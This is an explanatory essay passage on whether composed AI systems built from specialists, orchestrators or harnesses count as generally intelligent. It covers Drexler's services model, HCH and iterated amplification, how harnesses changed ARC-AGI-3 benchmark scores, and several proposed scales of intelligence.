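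Drexler describes a similar mechanism. A learned model represents each task and each service as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The numbers might stand for translation, law and images, for example. The system sends each task to the service with the most similar vector. If the vectors have length 1, one way to measure similarity is to multiply their matching numbers and add the products.

| | Translation | Law | Images | Similarity to the task |
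|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: translate a Spanish lease | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Spanish translator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| French legal translator | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Image labeller | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The dispatcher sends the Spanish lease to the French translator because none of the numbers in the vectors represents the language. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers, and Drexler suggests training them so that similarity predicts how well a service will do a task, which could prevent this mistake. But then the vectors contain the system's knowledge of which differences matter, and the dispatcher's rules are simple only because the difficult part, learning those differences, happened in training. The lookup is easy, and Drexler cites a method that finds the 100 closest matches among more than 10 million vectors in milliseconds.

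A question such as "Why did our sales in Spain fall?" is harder to assign, because it isn't close to any one specialist. Someone has to think of checking prices, competitors, delivery times and the accounts, and then decide what the answers mean together. Drexler's model includes services that coordinate other services, so the dispatcher could send the question to one of those.

Ngo objects that an orchestrator that can combine parts for any new task needs a broad understanding of the world. If so, this weakens the argument that narrow systems could add up to general intelligence, because the orchestrator would already be generally intelligent and the narrow parts would be its tools.

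Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the orchestrator could itself consist of limited services. He thinks the disagreement would then be about whether such an orchestrator could compete with a unified one. Another possible reply is that a manager doesn't have to be as good at engineering as the engineers. That seems right, but a manager who knows a little about everything is still a generalist.

Drexler's evidence is mixed. He points out that companies do things no employee could do alone, but companies consist of people, who are already generally intelligent. He also cites a mixture-of-experts network for translation, whose several thousand experts specialised without anyone assigning their specialities. Neither the experts nor the component that chose among them had anything like general intelligence. However, they were all trained together on one kind of task, so the network shows that a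 system can learn to divide labour, but it is much weaker evidence about connecting separately built services to handle tasks of every kind.

Even broad language models find coordination difficult. Those that Gao and colleagues tested as orchestrators generally had the most trouble integrating the results.

### A tree of people who consult copies of themselves

A thought experiment by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano avoids the orchestrator problem by making every part a capable person. In it, Hugh can ask a machine questions, and it answers exactly as he would if he also had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH" (Pace, *Humans Consulting HCH*).

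In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described the idea behind HCH. One way to define a good answer is as what a person would say with more time to think and more resources. HCH makes this definition specific by letting the person split the question among copies of themselves.

Suppose each copy works for an hour and asks ten sub-questions, and the tree has five levels below Hugh. The tree then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 people, who together do about 56 years of full-time work. This is enough for many tasks that Hugh couldn't do in an hour, such as checking every invoice of a large company.

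But one person working for 56 years would learn along the way. Someone working on a physics problem could learn calculus in the first year and use it for the rest. If Hugh has never studied calculus, none of his copies has either, and an hour is too short to learn it. The tree could learn it only if learning calculus also splits into hour-long pieces, with results short enough to pass on in a message. The main disagreement about HCH is whether understanding can be divided like this.

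Hugh is as good an orchestrator as we could reasonably ask for, so if HCH fails at a task that one person could eventually do, the failure must come from splitting the task or from communication. Success would be weaker evidence about narrow parts, since it would support the argument for them only if the questions at the bottom of the tree were simple enough for a narrow system to answer.

### Experiments on factored cognition

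Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the idea with real people. In its approach, called factored cognition, many people each work on a small piece of a problem with very little context. Ought (2018) described two web apps for these experiments. In Mosaic, participants had to work through a tree of questions and sub-questions. Ought dropped this structure in Relay to see how people would split problems on their own.

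Ought later switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work. In the experiment reported in Ought (2020), participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. If a claim was false, at least one step in its argument should have looked implausible to someone.

Judgements of whether the claims were true were no better than chance when there were no supporting steps to examine. They were better than chance for a range of settings when there were one or two levels of steps. Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but warned that the experiment had methodological limitations.

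This result modestly supports the premises about splitting and communication, because people who each knew almost nothing about the whole argument collectively learned something about whether it was sound. But the arguments were short and already divided into steps. Writing a good argument or finding the steps in a messy problem is a different task. The participants were also people rather than narrow systems.

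EleutherAI, which does open research on language models, tried factored cognition on arithmetic with nested brackets, using OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. The model either gave the answer directly or worked it out in steps.

| Levels of nesting | Direct answer | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Splitting the problem made GPT-3 about four times as accurate at one level and almost eleven times as accurate at three. Its accuracy still fell quickly as the number of levels rose, because the final answer is right only if every step is. The brackets also determine how to split the problem, so the model didn't have to work that out. Current models solve such sums easily, but the million-step puzzle had the same two difficulties.

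### Training a model on the tree's answers

A tree of 111,111 people is too expensive to use for every question. Christiano's proposal for getting its benefits more cheaply is called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification. It works as follows:

1. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, which answer sub-questions. This is the amplification step.
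2. A new model trains to give the same answers directly, without the person or the copies. This is the distillation step.
3. Copies of the new model replace the old assistants, and the cycle repeats.

Each round trains the next model to imitate *A(M)*, a person who can consult the current model *M*. If the imitation is perfect, a single call to the model after one round gives the answer of a person with assistants. After two rounds, it gives the answer of a person whose assistants have their own assistants, and after five, it replaces the whole tree in the example above. Each training answer needs only one hour of a person's time and ten calls to the model.

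Imitation is imperfect in practice, and errors can multiply from round to round. Suppose the assistants are wrong 1% of the time, the person makes a mistake 1% of the time, and any wrong sub-answer out of ten spoils the result. If the errors are independent and each new model copies the results exactly, the first new model is wrong 10.5% of the time and the second 67%. If the person corrects 95% of wrong sub-answers, the error rate instead settles at about 2%. With ten sub-answers per question, the person has to correct more than 90% of the wrong ones to stop errors from multiplying.

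Ngo suspects that his objection about tasks that don't split also applies to iterated amplification, but less strongly. The upper levels of the tree of subtasks can divide a problem in ways that no person would understand, as long as people can do the pieces at the bottom.

The proposal uses composition only to produce training data for a single model, which is the final product. If the proposal works, narrow or limited parts could lead to general intelligence without being components of the finished system.

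### Are specialised parts cheaper?

Even if one system could do everything, it might be too expensive to use for everything. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a leading model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents, and for software that decides which one to use. Harnesses make agents more specialised still, because a harness designed for one field can make an agent worse at other things. Drexler similarly argues that because organic chemistry and customer relations have little in common, it makes sense for different systems to learn them in parallel.

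*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that he overlooked foundation models, which learn from very broad data and then need only a little more training for each task. In its hypothetical example, automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a foundation model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. Automating one task costs the same either way, but automating 100 tasks costs $100 trillion from scratch and about $1.1 trillion with a foundation model.

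Specialised models can still be cheaper to run. Suppose a general model costs 1 cent per call, and a company can spend $90,000 on a small model that does one job equally well for 0.1 cents per call. The small model pays for itself after 10 million calls. According to the essay, this will probably happen with tasks such as translation, but not with jobs such as running a company, where very general abilities are useful.

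Tomašev and colleagues also stress the cost of connecting agents. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which lets models use outside tools and data, lower this cost. If it stays high, the network will stay sparse and a patchwork AGI will take longer to emerge.

These arguments make it likely that AI services will remain varied, but they give weaker support to the idea that narrow systems will add up to a general one. If companies make specialists by adapting a foundation model, much of the generality is already in that model before the specialists are made.

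### When the parts are already broad

Tomašev and colleagues based their hypothesis partly on the limits of individual agents. They wrote that no model had come close to the full range of human abilities, and that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A model with a three-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

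The best models have since gone well past three hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the research organisation METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, although a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. These figures measure the length of the tasks a model can handle, not their variety, so they don't show that any model has general intelligence. But they remove one reason to expect groups of agents to reach general intelligence before single models do.

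Today's composed systems therefore look more like Hugh and his copies than like the dispatcher and the specialists. Given the right tools by its harness, one language model can search, read filings, run code and write the summary. It can also act as the orchestrator and learn many new tasks from written instructions. This range of abilities makes the premises about splitting and orchestration easier to satisfy, but it makes the conclusion less surprising, because if a system of such models turned out to be generally intelligent, most of its breadth would have come from the models.

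Composition can still give broad models more working time, separate context windows and independent checks. It can make up for an ability one model lacks only if another part of the system has it. Copies of one model all lack the same abilities, and *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that problems in a foundation model may carry over to all the specialists derived from it. Models from different developers may not differ enough either. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

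People could do some of the tasks that none of the models can, such as those that require a body. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow tasks while the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

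## Where the system being measured begins and ends

To judge whether a composed system is generally intelligent, we must decide what belongs to it. Suppose a language model solves a puzzle with the help of saved notes, a program that runs its code, and a second model that helps when the first makes no progress. We could attribute the solution to the language model alone or to the whole system. This choice can make the same model look mediocre or nearly perfect. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games.

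### A test of learning new games

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 25 of them public. Each game has several levels on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is given no rules or goal, and has to discover what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win.

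The score depends on how many moves a system needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the system takes *a*, its score for the level is

(*h/a*)²

ARC Prize caps *h/a* at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. A system scores 25% on a level if it takes twice as many moves as the baseline, and 4% if it takes five times as many, which is about where ARC Prize stops a run. Later levels count for more, with weights from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. If a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth, and fails the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%. The total score is the average over all the games.

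The score counts only the moves a system makes in the game, not any reasoning, code execution or simulated moves that come before them. A composed system can therefore improve its score by using more computation, although ARC Prize reports the cost separately.

A score of 100% is also harder to reach than it sounds. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two finished it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

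### What the model remembers between moves

A game can take hundreds of moves, and the harness calls the model again for each one. The model's information about the game at each call therefore depends on what the harness has kept.

ARC Prize's original harness gave the model a record of past moves and the accompanying short replies, but deleted the private reasoning behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only 42 full grids.

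OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary when it got too long (OpenAI calls this compaction). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. The model spent less time on each move because it no longer had to work out the game from the beginning. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores 48%, so the model looks far below average under the original settings but only somewhat below average under the new ones.

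The harness also affects how we explain a model's failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models' games and found that GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but didn't commit to it. In one game about mirrored movement, it noticed the mirror effect and then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize treated this as a weakness of the model. But a harness that discards a model's reasoning after every move could also make it abandon good ideas, and OpenAI later traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to this loss of reasoning.

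OpenAI's result is for a later model, so GPT-5.5's failures may still have come mostly from the model itself. Forgetting also seems less likely to explain some of Claude Opus 4.7's mistakes. It won the first level of one game with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept applying that theory on the second level, where it didn't work.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize shows to model providers during tests but doesn't publish. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's reasoning between calls and compact long conversations. The table gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

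| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

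The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every level, so its advantage didn't come from a larger budget. At maximum effort, Astra with the adapter needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra scored 34 points higher using the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than using the Standard harness at maximum effort. If "none" switches private reasoning off, the adapter has little reasoning to preserve at that setting. Most of the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% would then have to come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

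Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning in the Standard harness. Perhaps a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into its replies, which the harness keeps. The differences between effort levels with the adapter are too small to mean much, since ARC Prize's policy is to base each result on a single run.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. About 55 points of the 92-point gap are the difference between the two models in that harness, and the other 37 are the difference between Astra's scores in the two harnesses.

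Newer models score too close to 100% to leave much room for such gaps. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5%.

### Harnesses from other developers

NVIDIA reports a larger contrast for AVO, a system it first used to speed up low-level programs for graphics processors. In that work, AVO ran for seven days and tried more than 500 approaches. It has a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the main agent when it stops making progress. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the agent and gave it a new interface to the games. With Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO scored 100% on the public games, completing all 183 levels. ARC Prize's figure for Claude Opus 5 is about 30%.

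NVIDIA's subtitle describes this as AVO raising the model from 30% to 100%. But NVIDIA warns further down that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the two tests used different reasoning settings, agent systems and evaluation set-ups. The games were different too, since ARC Prize doesn't put scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. We can't easily correct for the different games, because the ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the public ones as easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

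AVO's design may also have been unnecessary. According to NVIDIA, a different harness called VISTA completed the same 183 levels with Claude Opus 5. VISTA took 7,542 moves to AVO's 6,624, but NVIDIA didn't test which of the many differences between the two systems made AVO need fewer moves.

The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives an example of how unevenly a harness can help. Researchers at Duke University built one that lets a model run Python code to search the record of its moves. In a variant of one public game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

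ARC Prize concludes that the models could read the grids well enough, since with the right harness Opus 4.6 solved a game that it had failed completely. This seems right, at least for that game. ARC Prize also concludes that such harnesses are no use for measuring progress towards AGI, because success on games their designers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones.

The example supports this second conclusion less well. The designers had worked with three games, and the one where Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% wasn't among them, so the harness carried over to at least one new game. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the Duke team reports that its agent averaged 50.2% over all the public games.

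The same leaderboard shows that memory and the ability to run code aren't enough by themselves for a high score. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an agent harness with both, and it scored 5.2%. Most entries don't name the model they use, so readers can't tell whether a high score comes from a good harness or a good model.

### The model, the product or the whole system

ARC Prize originally said that its official leaderboard would use no harness, because a future AGI shouldn't need help designed for a particular task. But some software has to send the grid to the model and select what to carry over to the next move, and that software is also a harness by the definition used here. ARC Prize can keep it minimal and use the same one for every model.

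ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

OpenAI argues for testing models as people use them. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a conversation, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex work this way, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures something most users will never encounter. This is a good argument for someone choosing a product, but it is weaker for comparing models, because if every developer chooses its own settings, a higher score may only reflect better settings.

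TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. The difference is small in practice because, as TNW also says, any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's programming interface.

ARC Prize first drew the boundary at that interface. Its original rules let a model use tools as long as they ran on the provider's side, out of sight. But what counts as part of the system then changes whenever a company moves a feature across the interface. The ARC-AGI-3 paper predicts that the best ideas from harnesses will end up inside the providers' services. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If a company started storing a model's reasoning on its own servers by default, the official score might rise even though the model's parameters hadn't changed.

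### Workarounds and notebooks

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) favors testing mental abilities separately, because a system might complete a general task by compensating for an ability it lacks. For example, an agent that can't form lasting memories might finish a game by keeping notes and rereading them before every move. If we only check whether it finishes, we won't notice the missing ability. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories.

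A workaround can also fail where the real ability would succeed. Suppose the colour of a door on the second level turns out to matter on the sixth. A person might remember it without trying, but an agent that relies on notes can recover the colour only if it wrote it down. In the Standard harness, Astra wrote notes in its own dense shorthand, which fit a lot into little space, but it still had to choose what to record. This may explain part of the gap between its two scores.

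The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a much wider boundary in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Under their parity principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside the head. In their main example, Inga remembers a museum's address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries and trusts without question. They argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up.

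By this principle, preserved reasoning belongs to the system, since people keep their reasoning in their heads. An agent's notes also belong to the system if the agent always has them and relies on them.

The two views are compatible because they suit different questions. A doctor tracking the progress of Otto's disease should test him without the notebook, but a friend who wants to know whether he can get to the museum should let him use it. Similarly, we should test a composed system with its notes to find out which tasks it can do. Knowing which of its abilities depend on the notes helps us predict where it will fail.

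The parity principle can't settle every case, however. ARC Prize made a harness that replays people's solutions to the public games, and its leaderboard lists a "Human Intelligence Harness" at 95.3%. If a player had memorised those solutions, we would call the memory part of the player's mind, so by the parity principle the recording is part of the system. Yet the score doesn't measure whether the system can learn a new game, so we need other criteria to exclude help of this kind.

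### Three criteria for a boundary

We could ask whether a system's parts stay the same from task to task, whether anyone added any of them after seeing the task, and whether the people it is compared with had similar aids. The table applies these criteria to four of the set-ups above.

| Set-up | Same parts for other tasks | Nothing added after people saw the games | Human testers had similar aids |
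|---|---|---|---|
| Provider Adapter | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| AVO | The agent, but not the interface | The agent, but not the interface | Partly |
| Duke harness | Across the games | No | No |
| Replay of human solutions | No | No | No |

If a part of the system stays the same for every task, how general its help has to be depends on how different the tasks are. For example, a harness could include an instruction to press every key once and note what moves. The instruction would stay the same in all 135 games but would be useless for filling in a tax return. AVO does well by this standard, because NVIDIA developed its memory and supervisor for a completely different kind of work.

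The criterion should also apply only to parts that people supply. ARC Prize tested Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. These programs are useful only for that game, but Astra made them itself. Excluding them would be a mistake, because the ability to make a tool for a new task is evidence of generality.

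**Additions after seeing the task.** This criterion excludes the recorded solutions. The Provider Adapter is a less clear case, because OpenAI first tried the adapter's settings on these games after studying why its model had failed. But the features came from OpenAI's existing products and contain no information about the games.

Inside information can also come from another model. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (2026), by the software company Agno, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.3% on its own and 96.4% with notes that another model had made. The second score no longer measures how well Gemini learns an unfamiliar game.

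Information can also enter through training. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct number code for colours in an earlier ARC test, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. This suggests that the model had seen similar puzzles in training. For a test of learning, the criterion should therefore be whether the system already had any information about the tasks, whatever its source. Such prior information is less likely with hidden games, so Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games is better evidence of learning than AVO's 100% on the public ones.

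ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, but they could remember what they had been thinking. The Standard harness deletes reasoning that a person would remember, but it allows notes that the testers couldn't make. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human test because it preserves the reasoning, although a summary may keep more exact details than a person would remember.

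PRO-LONG and the Duke harness are further away, because people with a computer would probably need fewer moves too. We should therefore compare these systems with people who also have a computer, but this doesn't mean that the ability to run code lies outside them. The criterion helps us choose a fair comparison group, but it doesn't tell us where a system ends.

For questions about generality, the first two criteria give a reasonable boundary. The system should include anything people supply in advance that stays the same across a wide range of tasks and contains no information about the particular test. It should also include anything the system makes for itself during the test. By this standard, Astra with the Provider Adapter and Astra with the Standard harness are different systems, and both scores are valid.

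The same boundary matters for the claim that narrow systems could combine into a general one. If an engineer has to reconnect the systems for each new kind of task, the engineer is one of the parts, and is already generally intelligent. To be generally intelligent without the engineer, the narrow systems would also have to reconnect themselves.

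## Scales of intelligence and where they place a composed system

Once we have decided what belongs to a composed system, we can try to say how intelligent it is. Researchers have proposed several scales for this. Some average a system's results over many tasks, while others measure how efficiently it learns or how many people it would outperform. A composed system can therefore score far above its parts on one scale and the same as them on another.

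To compare the scales, suppose a law model scores 90 out of 100 on law and 10 on chemistry, and a chemistry model scores 10 on law and 90 on chemistry. Each has an arithmetic mean of 50 and a geometric mean, the square root of the product, of 30. A router is a simple orchestrator that passes each question to one model and returns that model's answer. If it picks the better model with probability *r*, the system scores 90*r* + 10(1 − *r*) = 10 + 80*r* on both subjects, which is 90 for a perfect router and 74 for one that is right 80% of the time.

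### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula makes this precise:

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

- *π* is the agent, which can be anything that takes in the history of an interaction and outputs the next action.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum runs over every environment that a computer can simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1.
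- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K(μ)* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
- *2^(−K(μ))* is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

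The weights give higher scores to agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Narrow skill adds almost nothing to the score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because the table helps in many environments and Deep Blue can only play chess.

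The formula places no limits on what happens inside the agent, so a composed system counts as one agent. It also doesn't account for the amount of computation the agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. By the same reasoning, an ensemble that makes a million calls gets the same score as a single call that performs equally well. The scale can therefore show that a system outperforms its best part, but not that it does so with the same amount of computation.

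A perfect router scores at least as high as its best part. In every environment, it earns as much as whichever part does best there, and its score is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by a positive weight.

Like any other agent, the router can identify its environment only from the history so far, and two environments can begin in exactly the same way. Suppose law and chemistry are environments with ten equally valuable rounds each, and the router needs two rounds to identify which one it is in. If it picks a model at random for those two rounds and uses the best model for the other eight, it scores 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 on average.

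That can be worse than using one model all the time. If the shortest program for chemistry is four bits longer than the one for law, law has 16 times the weight. Counting only these two environments, the law model scores (16 × 90 + 10)/17, or 85.3, which beats the router's 82. The router does better if it starts with the law model and switches when the results are bad. It then scores 90 on law and 74 on chemistry, or 89.1 overall. Legg and Hutter's theoretically perfect agent, AIXI, reasons this way too, weighing how likely each environment is, given its simplicity and the history so far, and choosing the action with the highest expected reward.

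The length of the shortest program depends on the "reference machine" that runs it, which is roughly the choice of programming language. On a different machine, chemistry might have the shorter program by four bits. The chemistry model would then score 85.3 and the law model 14.7, although neither model had changed. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that this dependence makes the measure entirely subjective.

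Legg and Hutter anticipated part of this problem. They suggested using only simple reference machines and expected that switching between them would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but they admitted that they had no elegant way to choose the machine. The objection weakens any ranking of the two models, but it doesn't affect the argument about the perfect router, which scores 90 on either machine and holds its advantage in each environment separately.

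A different objection matters more for systems made of specialists. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the rest. An environment of 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a company could connect a thousand models that each do a complex job very well, and the score would hardly change. Legg and Hutter would probably accept this, since they wanted to measure general adaptability, but it makes the scale a poor guide to what such a system can do.

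Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that can't evaluate real agents directly. Legg and Hutter proposed estimating it by generating random programs, testing the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting the results by the programs' lengths.

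### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Universal intelligence measures learning speed indirectly, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards. François Chollet's 2019 definition is based entirely on learning. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, summarises it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill on novel tasks. If two systems reach the same skill, the more intelligent one is the one that began with less relevant knowledge or needed less practice.

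By this definition, the router's 90 on both subjects is weak evidence of intelligence. Suppose we give both models 20 worked examples in geology, and each improves from 10 to 15. Even a perfect router can choose only between two answers of about the same quality, so the system also scores about 15. The system knows more than either model, but it doesn't learn any better than they do. To learn better, it would need a part that learns quickly, or a part that trains new specialists, as in Drexler's proposal.

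The definition is hard to apply to a composed system because its knowledge and experience are spread over many parts. Experience should be counted across the whole system. Suppose one model needs 300 moves to learn a new game, while five copies that share their notes need 100 moves each. The copies may finish sooner, but the system uses 500 moves in total, so it learns less efficiently than the single model. A score that counted only the winning copy's moves would leave out the other 400 and overstate the system's efficiency.

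Prior knowledge doesn't add up in the same way, because five copies of one model contain no more knowledge than one copy. Two specialist models do contain more than one, but only the knowledge relevant to the new task should count. In the geology test, this would include most of the chemistry model's knowledge and little of the law model's. It would also include what people built into the connections between models. A rule that sends questions about minerals to the chemistry model is prior knowledge if an engineer wrote it, but if the router learned it from 1,000 graded questions, those questions are experience.

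Nobody knows how to put a number on the relevant knowledge of a model trained on much of the internet, so we can't calculate its efficiency directly. Chollet instead uses puzzles that are new and need only very basic knowledge, so that differences in prior knowledge matter less. ARC-AGI-3 follows the same approach and counts a player's moves as a measure of experience. The approach works only if the puzzles are new to every part of the system.

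### Levels of AGI

Other scales measure performance directly and compare it with human performance. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on both how well a system performs and how many kinds of task it can do.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
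| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than all people |

Each level has a narrow version, for a single task or a small set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range. Aguilera Briones reports that the framework placed leading language models at Emerging AGI. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

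If we read the scores in the example as percentiles of skilled adults, the law model is an Expert narrow system. It isn't Competent across both subjects, because its chemistry score is at the 10th percentile. The perfect router is at the 90th percentile in both. If law and chemistry were the only things people could do, connecting two narrow systems would have produced an Expert AGI without changing either model.

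With the router that is right 80% of the time, the system's answers average the 74th percentile, which would make it Competent. But 80% of its answers are at the 90th percentile and the rest are at the 10th. A skilled adult at the 74th percentile would be much more consistent, and probably more useful to a client who can't tell which answers are bad. The levels can therefore overrate a system with an unreliable router unless we also measure how much its performance varies.

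Aguilera Briones objects that definitions of this kind leave important choices unstated, such as which people the system has to beat, at which tasks, and with how much access and effort. Access and effort matter especially for composed systems, since more calls or better tools can move a system up a level. The natural reply is to specify the tests, the comparison group and the conditions in advance, as Google DeepMind tried to do in 2026 with a framework described below.

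### t-AGI

Richard Ngo, who criticised Drexler's proposal, calls a system a *t*-AGI in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-second AGI would have to be better at recognising objects and answering trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would also have to be better at sitting exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Ngo thought that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs.

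The time limit applies only to the experts. Ngo deliberately leaves open how many copies of a model run and for how long, because he expects that a system that can do a task will almost always need only a tiny share of the world's computing power. A composed system can therefore have any number of parts. As with universal intelligence, reaching a level doesn't show whether the system would outperform its best part given the same computing power.

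Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are in law and half in chemistry, and the scores in the example are the percentages of tasks on which a model beats most experts. Each model then succeeds on exactly half of the tasks, which isn't "most", so neither is a one-hour AGI alone. The system with the perfect router succeeds on 90% and the one with the 80% router on 74%, so both are one-hour AGIs. Any router that chooses the better model more than half the time would be enough. A composed system can easily reach a threshold of "most" if its parts are good at different things.

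Ngo extends the scale to groups of people. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*, and he thinks of superintelligence as a (one year, eight billion)-AGI. Here *n* is the number of people, not the number of parts in the system. A thousand copies of a model might fail to beat two experts if the copies coordinate badly.

Composition can raise *t* much more easily for some tasks than for others. Reading and summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person about a month, but 1,000 copies of a model could read ten pages each. An engineer commenting on Ngo's post describes spending a month or two designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. More readers wouldn't have helped him much, because he was developing a set of interconnected concepts, which later let him list the consequences of a design change almost immediately.

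He uses this to criticise the scale. An expert's one-second answer may depend on months or years of earlier learning, so it seems wrong to call it a one-second task. Ngo replies that the real task in this case is a month of research on lidar, which requires a one-month AGI. Questions about the particular device one expert has studied are too specific to be a fair test.

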